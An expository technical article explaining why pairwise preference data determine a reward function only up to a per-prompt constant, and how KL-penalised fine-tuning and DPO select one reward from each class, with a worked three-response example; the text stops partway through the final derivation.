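# Why preference data do not fix a unique reward function, and how preference-based fine-tuning chooses one

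## Preference data, reward models and fine-tuned policies

In preference-based fine-tuning, developers show people several answers to the same question, record which ones they prefer, and adjust a language model to make answers of the preferred kind more probable. The usual mathematical account assumes that each answer has a hidden number, its reward, and that the answer with the higher reward is more likely to be chosen. Comparisons then determine the difference between two answers' rewards but not the rewards themselves, because people report only which answer they prefer, not how good each one is. Training still produces a single model, so the procedure must either choose among the rewards that fit the data or make that choice irrelevant.

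### Prompts, responses and policies

A prompt, x, is the text that the model receives, which may be a question, an instruction or a conversation so far. A response, y, is a complete answer to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's response. A single comparison consists only of a prompt, a preferred response y_w (w for "winner") and a rejected response y_l (l for "loser").

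A language model generates a response to a prompt by randomly sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. The resulting distribution over responses y to a prompt x is the model's policy, π(y|x), and its probabilities sum to one for each prompt. The term "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Fine-tuning starts from a reference policy, π_ref, usually a model that its developers have already trained on human-written demonstrations. π_ref stays fixed while fine-tuning changes π.

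In a small example, one prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A real model has vastly more possible responses, but the same formulas apply.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

A reward function r(x, y) assigns a number to each prompt-response pair. In the standard procedure, developers first fit a reward function to the comparisons, then train a policy to earn high reward. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted rewards to people's choices between short movie clips of a system's behaviour. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Their labelers picked the best of four continuations from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. About 5,000 choices were enough for the style tasks, while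 the summarization models used 60,000. The researchers had first tried absolute scores, but people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numbers, and comparisons proved almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

The procedure became widely known through OpenAI's InstructGPT models. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors supplied the human data, and labelers ranked four to nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, which is one reason to model choices as probabilistic.

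The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),  where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The left side is the probability that a person who sees y₁ and y₂ as responses to x prefers y₁. On the right, the logistic function σ turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 1/2. If y₁'s reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds that the person prefers y₁. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to chess, where the difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

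In the example, let the true rewards of A, B and C be 0, ln 2 and ln 6, or roughly 0, 0.693 and 1.792. These values make the odds whole numbers. B's reward exceeds A's by ln 2, so the odds are 2 to 1 and people prefer B to A with probability 2/3. C's reward exceeds A's by ln 6, so the odds are 6 to 1 and people prefer C to A with probability 6/7. C's reward exceeds B's by ln 6 − ln 2 = ln 3, so the odds are 3 to 1 and people prefer C to B with probability 3/4.

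Developers do not know the true rewards, of course. They look for the reward function under which the recorded choices are most probable, which means minimising the loss

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here E stands for the average over the recorded comparisons and log for the natural logarithm. With the example's rewards, a record in which C beat B adds −log(3/4), about 0.29, to the sum, and a record of the less likely result, in which B beat C, adds −log(1/4), about 1.39. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression, the standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, with reward differences as the input. The reward model is often a language model whose final layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

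### Training the policy against the reward model

The second stage looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

In the first term x is a prompt from the training distribution, y is a response drawn from π itself, and E is the average over both. The second term is the KL penalty. Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another; for a single prompt,

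KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where Σ_y means a sum over all responses, and the penalty averages this quantity over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π moves probability onto responses that π_ref makes rare. The positive number β sets the price of moving. (Notation differs between authors. Liu and colleagues write τ for this weight, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write 1/β, so that a large β in their formulas means a weak penalty.)

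According to Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy varied and near the kind of text on which the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, labelers judged only style, so they also relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. The usual training algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that restricts the size of each update.

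What the penalty does is easy to see in the example with β = 1:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Average reward | KL divergence | Average reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.621 | 0 | 0.621 |
| Always C: 0, 0, 1 | 1.792 | 1.386 | 0.405 |
| Mixed: 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 1.069 | 0.173 | 0.896 |

A policy that always gives the best response scores lower on this objective than the policy before training. The mixed policy, which favours C but still sometimes gives A and B, scores higher than both, though slightly below the best possible score.

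*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, DPO, that trains the policy directly on the comparisons with a logistic loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The trained policy still implies a reward for each response, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability for that response and the reference policy's.

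### What unlimited comparisons would settle

Now add 5 to all three rewards in the example, so that A, B and C have 5, 5.693 and 6.792.

| Comparison | Original reward difference | Difference after adding 5 | Preference probability, both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 0.693 − 0 = 0.693 | 5.693 − 5 = 0.693 | 2/3 |
| C over A | 1.792 − 0 = 1.792 | 6.792 − 5 = 1.792 | 6/7 |
| C over B | 1.792 − 0.693 = 1.099 | 6.792 − 5.693 = 1.099 | 3/4 |

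Nothing a labeler could do would distinguish the two sets of rewards. The loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so it is also the same for both, whatever choices are recorded.

Statisticians say that the reward is not identifiable. The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the word in 1949, and *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) quotes his reasoning. Koopmans supposed that the investigator knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, not just a very large sample, and asked what follows from it. A quantity is identifiable if that distribution determines it. Under the standard definition for a statistical model, given in *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), a parameter is identifiable when different values of it always produce different distributions. The rewards (0, 0.693, 1.792) and (5,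 5.693, 6.792) are different values that produce the same distribution, so the reward does not meet this definition. The difference between the rewards of B and A is identifiable, because anyone who knows that people prefer B to A with probability exactly 2/3 can calculate that it is ln 2.

Collecting more data reduces sampling error but does not solve this problem. If 30 people compare A and B, the share who prefer B will typically miss the true value of 2/3 by around 9 percentage points, and converting that share into a reward difference could easily give 0.3 or 1.1 instead of the true 0.693. With 3,000 people, the typical error falls below one percentage point, and it keeps shrinking as the sample grows. But three million comparisons are no more help than thirty in choosing between the original rewards and the same rewards with 5 added. Manski's own example of an identification problem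 is a survey in which some people do not respond. A larger sample also contains more missing answers, so the problem remains.

A different problem arises when the Bradley-Terry model is wrong. Under the model, odds multiply, so if the odds are 2 to 1 for B over A and 3 to 1 for C over B, they must be 6 to 1 for C over A. Real people's preferences may not follow this rule. Suppose people prefer B to A with probability 2/3 and C to B with probability 3/4, as before, but split evenly between C and A. No rewards reproduce all three probabilities. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives about 0.53 for B over A, 0.61 for C over B and 0.64 for C over A, each of them wrong by 0.14. More data of the same kind will only make the estimate of this compromise more precise. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and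 Ravikumar (2026) prove that the fit always picks, from the probabilities the model can produce, those with the smallest average KL divergence from the real ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data.

If the model of choice is wrong, no reward fits the data, whereas a lack of identifiability means that many rewards fit equally well. The two problems can occur together, since adding 5 to all the compromise rewards also leaves the predicted choices unchanged. A richer model does not necessarily help. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses one in which the labeler's attention and default choices matter alongside reward. This is surely closer to how tired people label text, but comparison probabilities alone cannot separate the three influences, and the paper argues that neither a larger reward network nor more comparisons of the same kind would do so. The constant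 in the example is a much milder problem, because the model there is right and the differences between rewards are still identifiable.

### Heights above an unknown floor

Mathematics has a standard way to handle objects that differ only in something that does not matter. For example, suppose someone measures a room and finds that the table top is 70 cm above the floor and the top shelf is 180 cm above it, but nobody knows the floor's height above sea level. The heights of the floor, table and shelf above sea level might be (0, 70, 180) cm or (500, 570, 680) cm, and measurements inside the room cannot distinguish the two.

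Two such lists are equivalent if adding one constant to every entry of the first gives the second. Every list is equivalent to itself, because the constant can be zero. If one list is equivalent to another, the second is also equivalent to the first, because the constant can be subtracted. If a first list is equivalent to a second and the second to a third, adding both constants to the first gives the third. A relation with these three properties is an equivalence relation, and it divides all possible lists into separate groups called equivalence classes. All lists in a class give the same result for every measurement that anyone can make inside the room.

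We can specify a class by naming one member, a representative. The rule "set the floor to zero" picks exactly one list from each class, called the canonical representative under that rule. The rule "set the table top to zero" would work just as well but pick a different list, and neither rule adds any information about sea level.

Rafailov and colleagues define the corresponding relation for rewards. Two reward functions r and r' belong to the same reward class if r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x), where f(x) may depend on the prompt x but not on the response y. With a single prompt, f(x) is one constant, such as the 5 in the example, and with many prompts it can be a different constant for each.

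## What comparisons reveal about a reward and what they leave open

Adding a function of the prompt, f(x), to a reward function leaves every Bradley-Terry probability unchanged, because f(x) cancels from every reward difference. Conversely, if two reward functions give the same Bradley-Terry probability for every pair of responses to every prompt, they differ only by a function of the prompt, so they belong to the same reward class.

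### Pairs and rankings

Suppose that r and r' give the same probabilities. The logistic function σ is strictly increasing, so two different reward differences cannot produce the same probability. For every prompt x and every pair of responses, therefore,

r'(x, y₁) − r'(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

and, after moving terms across,

r'(x, y₁) − r(x, y₁) = r'(x, y₂) − r(x, y₂)

The left side depends only on y₁ and the right side only on y₂, so r'(x, y) − r(x, y) must be the same for every response y to x. If we call this difference f(x), then r'(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). The proof uses only the fact that σ is strictly increasing.

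The labelers for InstructGPT ranked up to nine responses at once, and one might hope that a whole ranking would settle the constant. Under the usual model of rankings it does not. In the Plackett-Luce model, as Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) explain in *ResponseRank*, a ranking is a sequence of choices: a person picks the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the formula for k responses to one prompt:

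P( y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_k | x ) = ∏ᵢ exp(r(x, yᵢ)) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(r(x, yⱼ))

In the running example, the exponentials of the rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 6. C comes first with probability 6/9, and B then beats A with probability 2/3, so the ranking C, B, A has probability 4/9. Adding f(x) to the rewards multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels from each fraction.

For the converse, the probability that a response ranks first is the sum of the probabilities of all rankings that put it first. Here those sums are 1/9 for A, 2/9 for B and 6/9 for C. The ratio of any two is the exponential of the difference between the two responses' rewards. For example, C's sum is 3 times B's, and C's reward exceeds B's by ln 3. Two reward functions with the same ranking probabilities therefore have the same reward differences, and the rest of the proof is the same as for pairs.

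### How much people have to compare

The proof assumed that we know the probability for every pair, but it is enough to know it for the pairs people have compared, provided those pairs form a connected graph. In this graph, each response is a dot, each compared pair is joined by a line, and a path of lines links every response to every other. The reward difference between any two responses is the sum of the differences along a path between them. In the example, B's reward exceeds A's by ln 2 and C's exceeds B's by ln 3, so C's must exceed A's by ln 6 even if nobody ever compares C with A. Statisticians state the result for the "strengths" of items such as sports teams. Strengths that reproduce the exact probabilities on a connected graph are unique up to one additive constant, so *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) imposes a restriction to remove that constant.

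If the graph of compared responses is in several separate pieces, the comparisons leave one constant free for each piece. For example, if labelers compare A with B but never compare either with C, C's reward could be 1.792 or −100 and fit the comparisons equally well. The difference matters once a policy has to give C some probability.

The f(x) in the definition of a reward class arises in the same way. Labelers only compare responses to the same prompt, so the responses to each prompt form at least one separate piece. A dataset with 10,000 prompts therefore leaves at least 10,000 constants undetermined.

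A formula for the reward can link prompts that the data leave unconnected. Liu and colleagues consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the prompt and response, so only differences between the two responses' features affect the choices. The weight on response length, for example, is the same for every prompt, so comparisons on one prompt help determine it for all of them. A feature such as prompt length is the same for both responses, so it cancels and no comparison can determine its weight.

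Connectivity affects what we could learn from the exact probabilities, but with a finite sample there may also be no best-fitting rewards. Suppose people compare each pair five times and C wins all ten of its comparisons. Raising C's reward always makes this record more probable, so no finite value fits best. Butler and Whelan point out in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that the estimated probabilities can then be exactly 0 or 1, which no finite rewards produce.

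The comparisons form a graph in which an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of each one. The graph is strongly connected if a path that follows the arrows leads from every response to every other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates Lester Ford's 1957 theorem that, once a rule has fixed the constant, a unique finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when the graph is strongly connected. A graph that is connected only when the arrows' directions are ignored does not meet this condition. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) adds that nobody can check for strong connection until the results of the comparisons are in.

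With the example's true rewards, C would win all ten comparisons about 11% of the time. With 50 comparisons per pair, the chance that C wins all 100 is less than one in a billion. More comparisons of the same pairs will never connect separate pieces of the graph, but if the graph is already connected, they will eventually produce the missing upsets, because under Bradley-Terry every response has some chance of beating any other.

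### Why errors are informative

The Bradley-Terry formula contains an assumption about how noisy people are. A more general version is

P( y₁ ≻ y₂ | x ) = σ( b · ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) )

where b measures how sharply choices respond to reward. The standard model sets b = 1. If b is unknown, nobody can distinguish the rewards (0, 0.693, 1.792) with b = 1 from (0, 1.386, 3.584) with b = 0.5, because only the product of b and the reward difference affects the choices. The scale of the reward is then free as well as its constant, although ratios of differences remain identifiable. C's lead over A is still about 2.6 times B's.

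If people never make mistakes, their comparisons reveal even less about the reward. They prefer C to B, B to A and C to A every time, so any three rewards that rank C above B and B above A fit the data.

| Assumption about choices | Rewards that fit equally well | A reward that fits as well as (0, 0.693, 1.792) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, known b | r(x, y) + f(x) | (5, 5.693, 6.792) |
| Bradley-Terry, unknown b | c · r(x, y) + f(x), with c > 0 | (5, 6.386, 8.584) |
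| No errors | Any reward with the same order within each prompt | (0, 1, 100) |

Error-prone labelers provide more information about rewards than perfect ones because, in the Bradley-Terry model, labelers choose the worse response less often when the difference in reward is larger. For example, if they choose the worse response one time in three when comparing A and B, one time in four with B and C, and one time in seven with A and C, then the difference in reward is smallest between A and B and largest between A and C.

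Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) stress in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this depends on the exact form of the noise. If labelers chose the better response with probability 0.9 whatever the pair, their errors in the three comparisons would give no information beyond the order of the responses.

Some evidence suggests that b differs a lot between people. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses 31,854 choices by 25 participants who judged which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true gap was known for every trial. The slope of the choice curve, which plays the role of b, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. A sixfold range on such a simple task makes it hard to assume that labelers of long answers share a common b, although judging angles is not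 the same as judging text.

A single choice in that dataset contained about 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. (One bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question.) Response time contained 0.035 bits about the size of this difference, because people decided faster when it was large. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times to train reward models. They rank comparisons made under similar conditions, such as by the same annotator, from fastest to slowest and fit reward differences to that ranking. In tests with simulated response times, their method matched the standard one with 61 to 83% of the data. Even a perfect ranking of comparisons by strength of preference would not determine the reward's scale or constant.

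### Which ambiguities matter

Skalse and colleagues offer a general way to compare data sources. They treat each source as a function that takes the true reward and returns everything that unlimited data would show. Two rewards are equivalent if the function returns the same result for both, and the equivalence classes form the source's invariance partition. For Bradley-Terry comparisons within prompts, these equivalence classes are the reward classes.

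Source A is no more ambiguous than source B if A distinguishes every pair of rewards that B distinguishes. This is the refinement order on partitions of the set of rewards. Bradley-Terry comparisons are less ambiguous than error-free ones, because two rewards that differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt always rank the responses to each prompt in the same order, while many rewards that give the same order differ in other ways. Some pairs of sources cannot be ordered, because each distinguishes rewards that the other does not. Combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than either has alone. Processing the data from a source can never reduce its ambiguity.

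The same definition gives a test for uses of a reward. A use tolerates the ambiguity of a source if all rewards that the source cannot distinguish lead to the same outcome. In the running example, the use is to choose a policy by its average reward minus the KL penalty, with β = 1:

| Policy (A, B, C) | Original rewards | All rewards plus 5 | All rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.621 | 5.621 | 1.242 |
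| Always C: 0, 0, 1 | 0.405 | 5.405 | 2.197 |
| Mixed: 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.896 | 5.896 | 1.965 |

Adding 5 to every reward raises every policy's score by 5, because each policy's probabilities sum to one, so the mixed policy still scores highest. Doubling the rewards makes "always C" score highest. An unknown constant therefore doesn't change the result of penalised training, but an unknown scale can, unless β changes in proportion. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give C under any reward with the right order. The penalty that keeps the policy near the reference thus also makes the sizes of reward differences matter.

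Skalse and colleagues prove their theorems for sequential tasks, in which a system moves through a finite set of states and receives a reward at each step, with later rewards discounted. A complete run starts in one of the task's possible starting states. A fragment is any finite stretch of steps, including a single step or none. The theorems assume unlimited data and a fixed task.

| Theorem | What people compare | How they choose | What remains undetermined |
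|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | All possible fragments | Bradley-Terry, known b | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| 3.9 | Complete runs | Bradley-Terry, known b | Potential shaping with one common value at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
| 3.10 | All possible fragments | No errors | At least the scale and the rewards of impossible steps; at most any change that preserves the order of single-step rewards and keeps zero at zero, plus the rewards of impossible steps |
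| 3.11 | Complete runs | No errors | At least the scale and everything listed for Theorem 3.9, and possibly more |
| 3.12 | Lotteries over complete runs | No errors, by average total reward | Exactly the scale and everything listed for Theorem 3.9 |

Potential shaping adds to each step's reward the difference in a state function between successive states. If that function has the same value at every starting state, shaping changes the total reward of every complete run by the same amount. The freedom described in Theorem 3.9 therefore amounts to the familiar arbitrary constant in the total reward, plus some choice in how that total is spread over the steps.

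Theorem 3.8 removes the constant because a fragment with no steps has a total reward of zero by definition. When people compare a step with nothing, their choices reveal whether the step's reward is positive, and the noise in those choices reveals its size. People who label language model responses cannot make this comparison. They also compare only responses to the same prompt, whereas Theorem 3.9 allows comparisons between runs with different starting points, so their data leave a separate constant for each prompt rather than one overall.

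Theorem 3.12 shows another way to learn the relative sizes of reward differences. Someone who never errs chooses between B for certain and a lottery that gives C with probability p and A otherwise. If they are indifferent at p = 0.387, then B's reward lies 38.7% of the way from A's to C's, as the example's rewards imply (ln 2 divided by ln 6). An ordering of the three responses alone does not determine this fraction.

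Skalse and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of most data sources is harmless for someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same task. The main exception is error-free comparisons, because they show only which result is better, and when outcomes are random the best action can depend on how much better it is. They acknowledge that their results assume people choose exactly as the model describes, which is unlikely in practice.

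### Annotators with different tastes

So far, all the choices have come from a single reward function. Suppose instead that half of the labelers have the example's rewards, (0, 0.693, 1.792), and the other half have the opposite rewards, (0, −0.693, −1.792). The first group prefers B to A with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, so the overall probability is 1/2. The overall probability is also 1/2 for the other two pairs. If each person answers only one question, the data look exactly as they would if everyone were indifferent between all three responses.

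*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves the general point with the same kind of mirror-image population. It assumes that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that vary between annotators. If each annotator makes only one comparison, the distribution of weights cannot be identified, however many annotators take part.

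Asking people to choose from three responses changes this. In the example, the first half of the population would pick A, B and C with probabilities 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67, and the second half with probabilities 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The whole population would pick them with probabilities of about 0.36, 0.26 and 0.38, whereas indifferent people would pick each a third of the time. B has the lowest probability because it is not the most likely choice in either half.

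Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem from econometrics, by Fox and colleagues (2012), under which a single choice per person among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights. It has further conditions:

- The features of all the options vary freely in a region around zero, so that the data can separate one feature's effect from another's.
- The options that a person sees do not depend on that person's tastes.
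- The moments of the distribution (the averages of the powers of the weights' size) are finite and do not grow too fast, which is true of the normal, uniform and exponential distributions.

Three-way choices reveal how tastes vary between people. This is consistent with the Plackett-Luce proof, because adding a constant to all of one person's rewards for a prompt still doesn't change that person's choice probabilities.

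The evidence that three-way choices help in training is modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated three personality types, two of them exact opposites, and had each simulated user make one choice. Their method groups users by estimated type and trains a separate policy for each type with DPO. After three-way choices, the best policy for each of the two opposed types predicted preferences with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% after pairwise choices. For the third type, accuracy was slightly lower with three-way choices (63% against 65%). Training on ample data with the true types known gave 71 to 77% accuracy. Chidambaram and colleagues proved identifiability only for rewards that are weighted sums of features, and list more general rewards as an open question.

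Enough varied two-way comparisons from the same person can also identify that person's weights, but Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number required grows with the number of weights, which makes this impractical for a large model. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or forced choices by people with no clear preference, and considers repeating questions and letting people abstain. In the mirror-image example, someone who compares A and C twice would give the same answer about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who is indifferent.

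A mixed population also makes a single fitted reward hard to interpret. Suppose 30% of people rate y₁ above y₂ by 10, while 70% rate y₂ above y₁ by 1. The average reward difference is 2.3 in favour of y₁, but y₁ wins only about 49% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry fit to unlimited data puts y₂ slightly ahead. This happens because the logistic function flattens out for large differences, so the minority would choose y₁ almost as often if their preference were half as strong.

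### Labelers with limited attention

People may also share the same values and still fail to notice what matters in an answer. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* writes the log-odds of a choice as

log-odds of y₁ over y₂ = η + b · ( R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₂) )

R is the reward a person would assign after careful thought. The attention multiplier b is zero or positive and can now differ from pair to pair. The default η covers everything that sways the choice regardless of R, such as the order or format of the answers. Economic work on the effort of paying attention motivates this formula, but the paper assumes it rather than deriving it in general.

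Proposition 3 of the paper concerns a finite set of pairs whose choice probabilities are known exactly and lie strictly between 0 and 1. For any rewards and any attention multipliers, some set of defaults reproduces these probabilities, so the data do not even determine which response is best. In the running example, careful rewards of (2, 1, 0) for A, B and C make A the best. With b = 1 for every pair, defaults of 1.69 for B over A, 3.79 for C over A and 2.10 for C over B give the observed probabilities of 2/3, 6/7 and 3/4.

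The proof is short because each pair has its own default, so there are as many free parameters as observations. Real defaults have more structure, and some are easy to remove. If labelers favour the answer on the left, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the log-odds cancels the effect. A preference for a familiar format is harder to remove because it is tied to the response itself. It acts like extra reward for that response, and a Bradley-Terry model can fit the resulting comparisons perfectly without revealing the bias.

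In the second part of Proposition 3, all defaults are zero. Any rewards that rank the majority choice higher in every pair can then fit the data with suitable attention multipliers. For example, rewards of (0, 1, 1.1) for A, B and C require multipliers of 0.69 for A and B, 1.63 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. The choices therefore determine only the order of the rewards, just as error-free choices do. A split near 50–50 may mean that two answers are almost equally good or that an important difference is hard to see. If attention is the same for every pair, only the scale of the rewards remains undetermined.

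Uneven attention can also make the standard fit rank responses in the wrong order. The paper gives an example with three responses, here called D, E and F, whose careful rewards are 2, 1 and 0. At one setting, people choose D over each of the others 60% of the time, but they choose E over F 88% of the time because that difference is easy to spot. The majority is correct on every pair, but if each pair appears equally often, E wins more comparisons in total than D, so the Bradley-Terry model ranks E first.

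The paper looked for such inconsistency in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds of each model beating the next would sum to zero around any loop of models, apart from sampling noise. Among 32 models and 15,001 decisive votes, the share of the log-odds that no set of scores could explain was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score per model was correct (p = 0.008). The misfit is small and weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. The votes also pool many prompts and voters, so differences in taste could produce the same pattern as limited attention.

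## How the policy-to-reference log-ratio selects one reward from each class

When people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and their comparisons connect all the responses to each prompt, the data determine a reward class but no single reward in it. The class is enough for training with a KL penalty, because two rewards have the same best policy exactly when they belong to the same class. Each class contains exactly one reward that equals β times the log-ratio between some policy and the reference, and that policy is the best one for the class. DPO uses this to fit a policy directly to the comparisons.

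### The best policy under a KL penalty

The penalised objective averages over prompts. If the policy's answers to one prompt can change without affecting its answers to any other, we can maximise the objective for each prompt separately:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that this derivation treats the policy as an arbitrary function, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all prompts. They prove that the resulting formulas no longer strictly hold once training includes common constraints such as early stopping.

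The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues turns J into a divergence. Since r equals β log exp(r/β), it can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / [ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) ] )

The quantities in square brackets are positive, but over all responses they sum to the partition function, Z(x), which is generally not one. Dividing each of them by Z(x) gives a proper policy:

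π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),  where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

The square bracket is therefore Z(x) · π*(y|x). Because log Z(x) is the same for every response and π sums to one, it comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* )

Only the second term depends on π. By Gibbs' inequality, KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (This follows from log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*/π and averaging over π gives −KL( π ‖ π* ) ≤ Σπ* − Σπ = 0.) So π* is the only policy that achieves the highest score, β log Z(x).

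For the running example with β = 1, the calculation is short:

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Reward r | 0 | 0.693 | 1.792 | |
| exp(r) | 1 | 2 | 6 | |
| Reference probability × exp(r) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Best policy π* | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

Here Z = 2.5, so the best possible score is log 2.5, or 0.916. Every other policy scores lower by exactly its divergence from π*, which is 0.020 for the mixed policy (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), 0.295 for the reference and 0.511 for "always C". Subtracting these from 0.916 gives the scores in the earlier tables.

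The formula for π* is older than DPO. Rafailov and colleagues cite several earlier sources for it, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control. It is easiest to read as a statement about odds:

π*(y₁|x) / π*(y₂|x) = [ π_ref(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ] · exp( (r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / β )

Under the best policy, π*, the odds between two responses are the reference's odds multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference in their rewards. For example, the reference gives A twice the probability of C, and the difference in reward multiplies the odds of C against A by 6, so π* gives C three times the probability of A.

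A smaller β makes this factor more extreme:

| β | Best policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.341, 0.241, 0.418 |
| 1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.048, 0.095, 0.857 |
| 0.1 | C above 0.9999 |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. At β = 0.1, a reward difference corresponding to a 2-to-1 preference for B over A multiplies the reference's odds of B over A by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. As β grows, the best policy approaches the reference, and as β shrinks towards zero, it approaches always choosing C. Hu and colleagues prove that policies trained with the DPO loss have the same two limits, provided that people sometimes choose each response in every pair.

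### One best policy for each class

Now add f(x) to every reward for the prompt x. Each term of the partition function gains the factor exp(f(x)/β), so the new partition function is

Z'(x) = exp( f(x)/β ) · Z(x)

The numerator of π* gains the same factor, so the factor cancels and the best policy stays the same. In the example, adding 5 to all rewards turns the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 into about 74.2, 74.2 and 222.6, and Z becomes about 371. Dividing by Z gives 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 again.

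This is Lemma 2 in the DPO paper. Lemma 1 is the corresponding statement about people's choices, that two rewards in the same class give the same probabilities for comparisons and rankings. The converses of both lemmas are also true. The earlier proof for Bradley-Terry choices showed this for Lemma 1.

To prove the latter, suppose that r and r' have the same best policy for the same β and the same reference policy. Then, for every response y,

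π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r'(x, y)/β) / Z'(x)

If π_ref(y|x) is positive, we can divide both sides by it. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r'(x, y) − r(x, y) = β log( Z'(x) / Z(x) )

The right side does not depend on y, so r and r' differ only by a function of the prompt.

Exact comparisons and penalised training therefore sort reward functions into the same classes. Two rewards have the same best policy if and only if they predict the same choices, so the data leave open only differences between rewards that do not affect the best policy.

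This match depends on knowing how sharply people's choices respond to reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by c. Doubling the example's rewards while keeping β = 1 gives the policy in the table for β = 0.5, where C has probability 0.857. Doubling both the rewards and β leaves the policy unchanged, because they enter the formula only as r/β. Someone who knows the best policy and the reference but not β therefore cannot tell rewards of (0, 0.693, 1.792) with β = 1 from rewards of (0, 1.386, 3.584) with β = 2.

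Comparisons distinguish these two sets of rewards under the standard Bradley-Terry model. The original rewards imply that people prefer B to A with probability 2/3, and the doubled rewards imply 4/5. Human choices thus fix the scale of the reward, but the developer is still free to choose β, which sets how far the policy should move in response to a given reward difference.

### The only log-ratio reward in a class

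Taking the logarithm of the formula for π* and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

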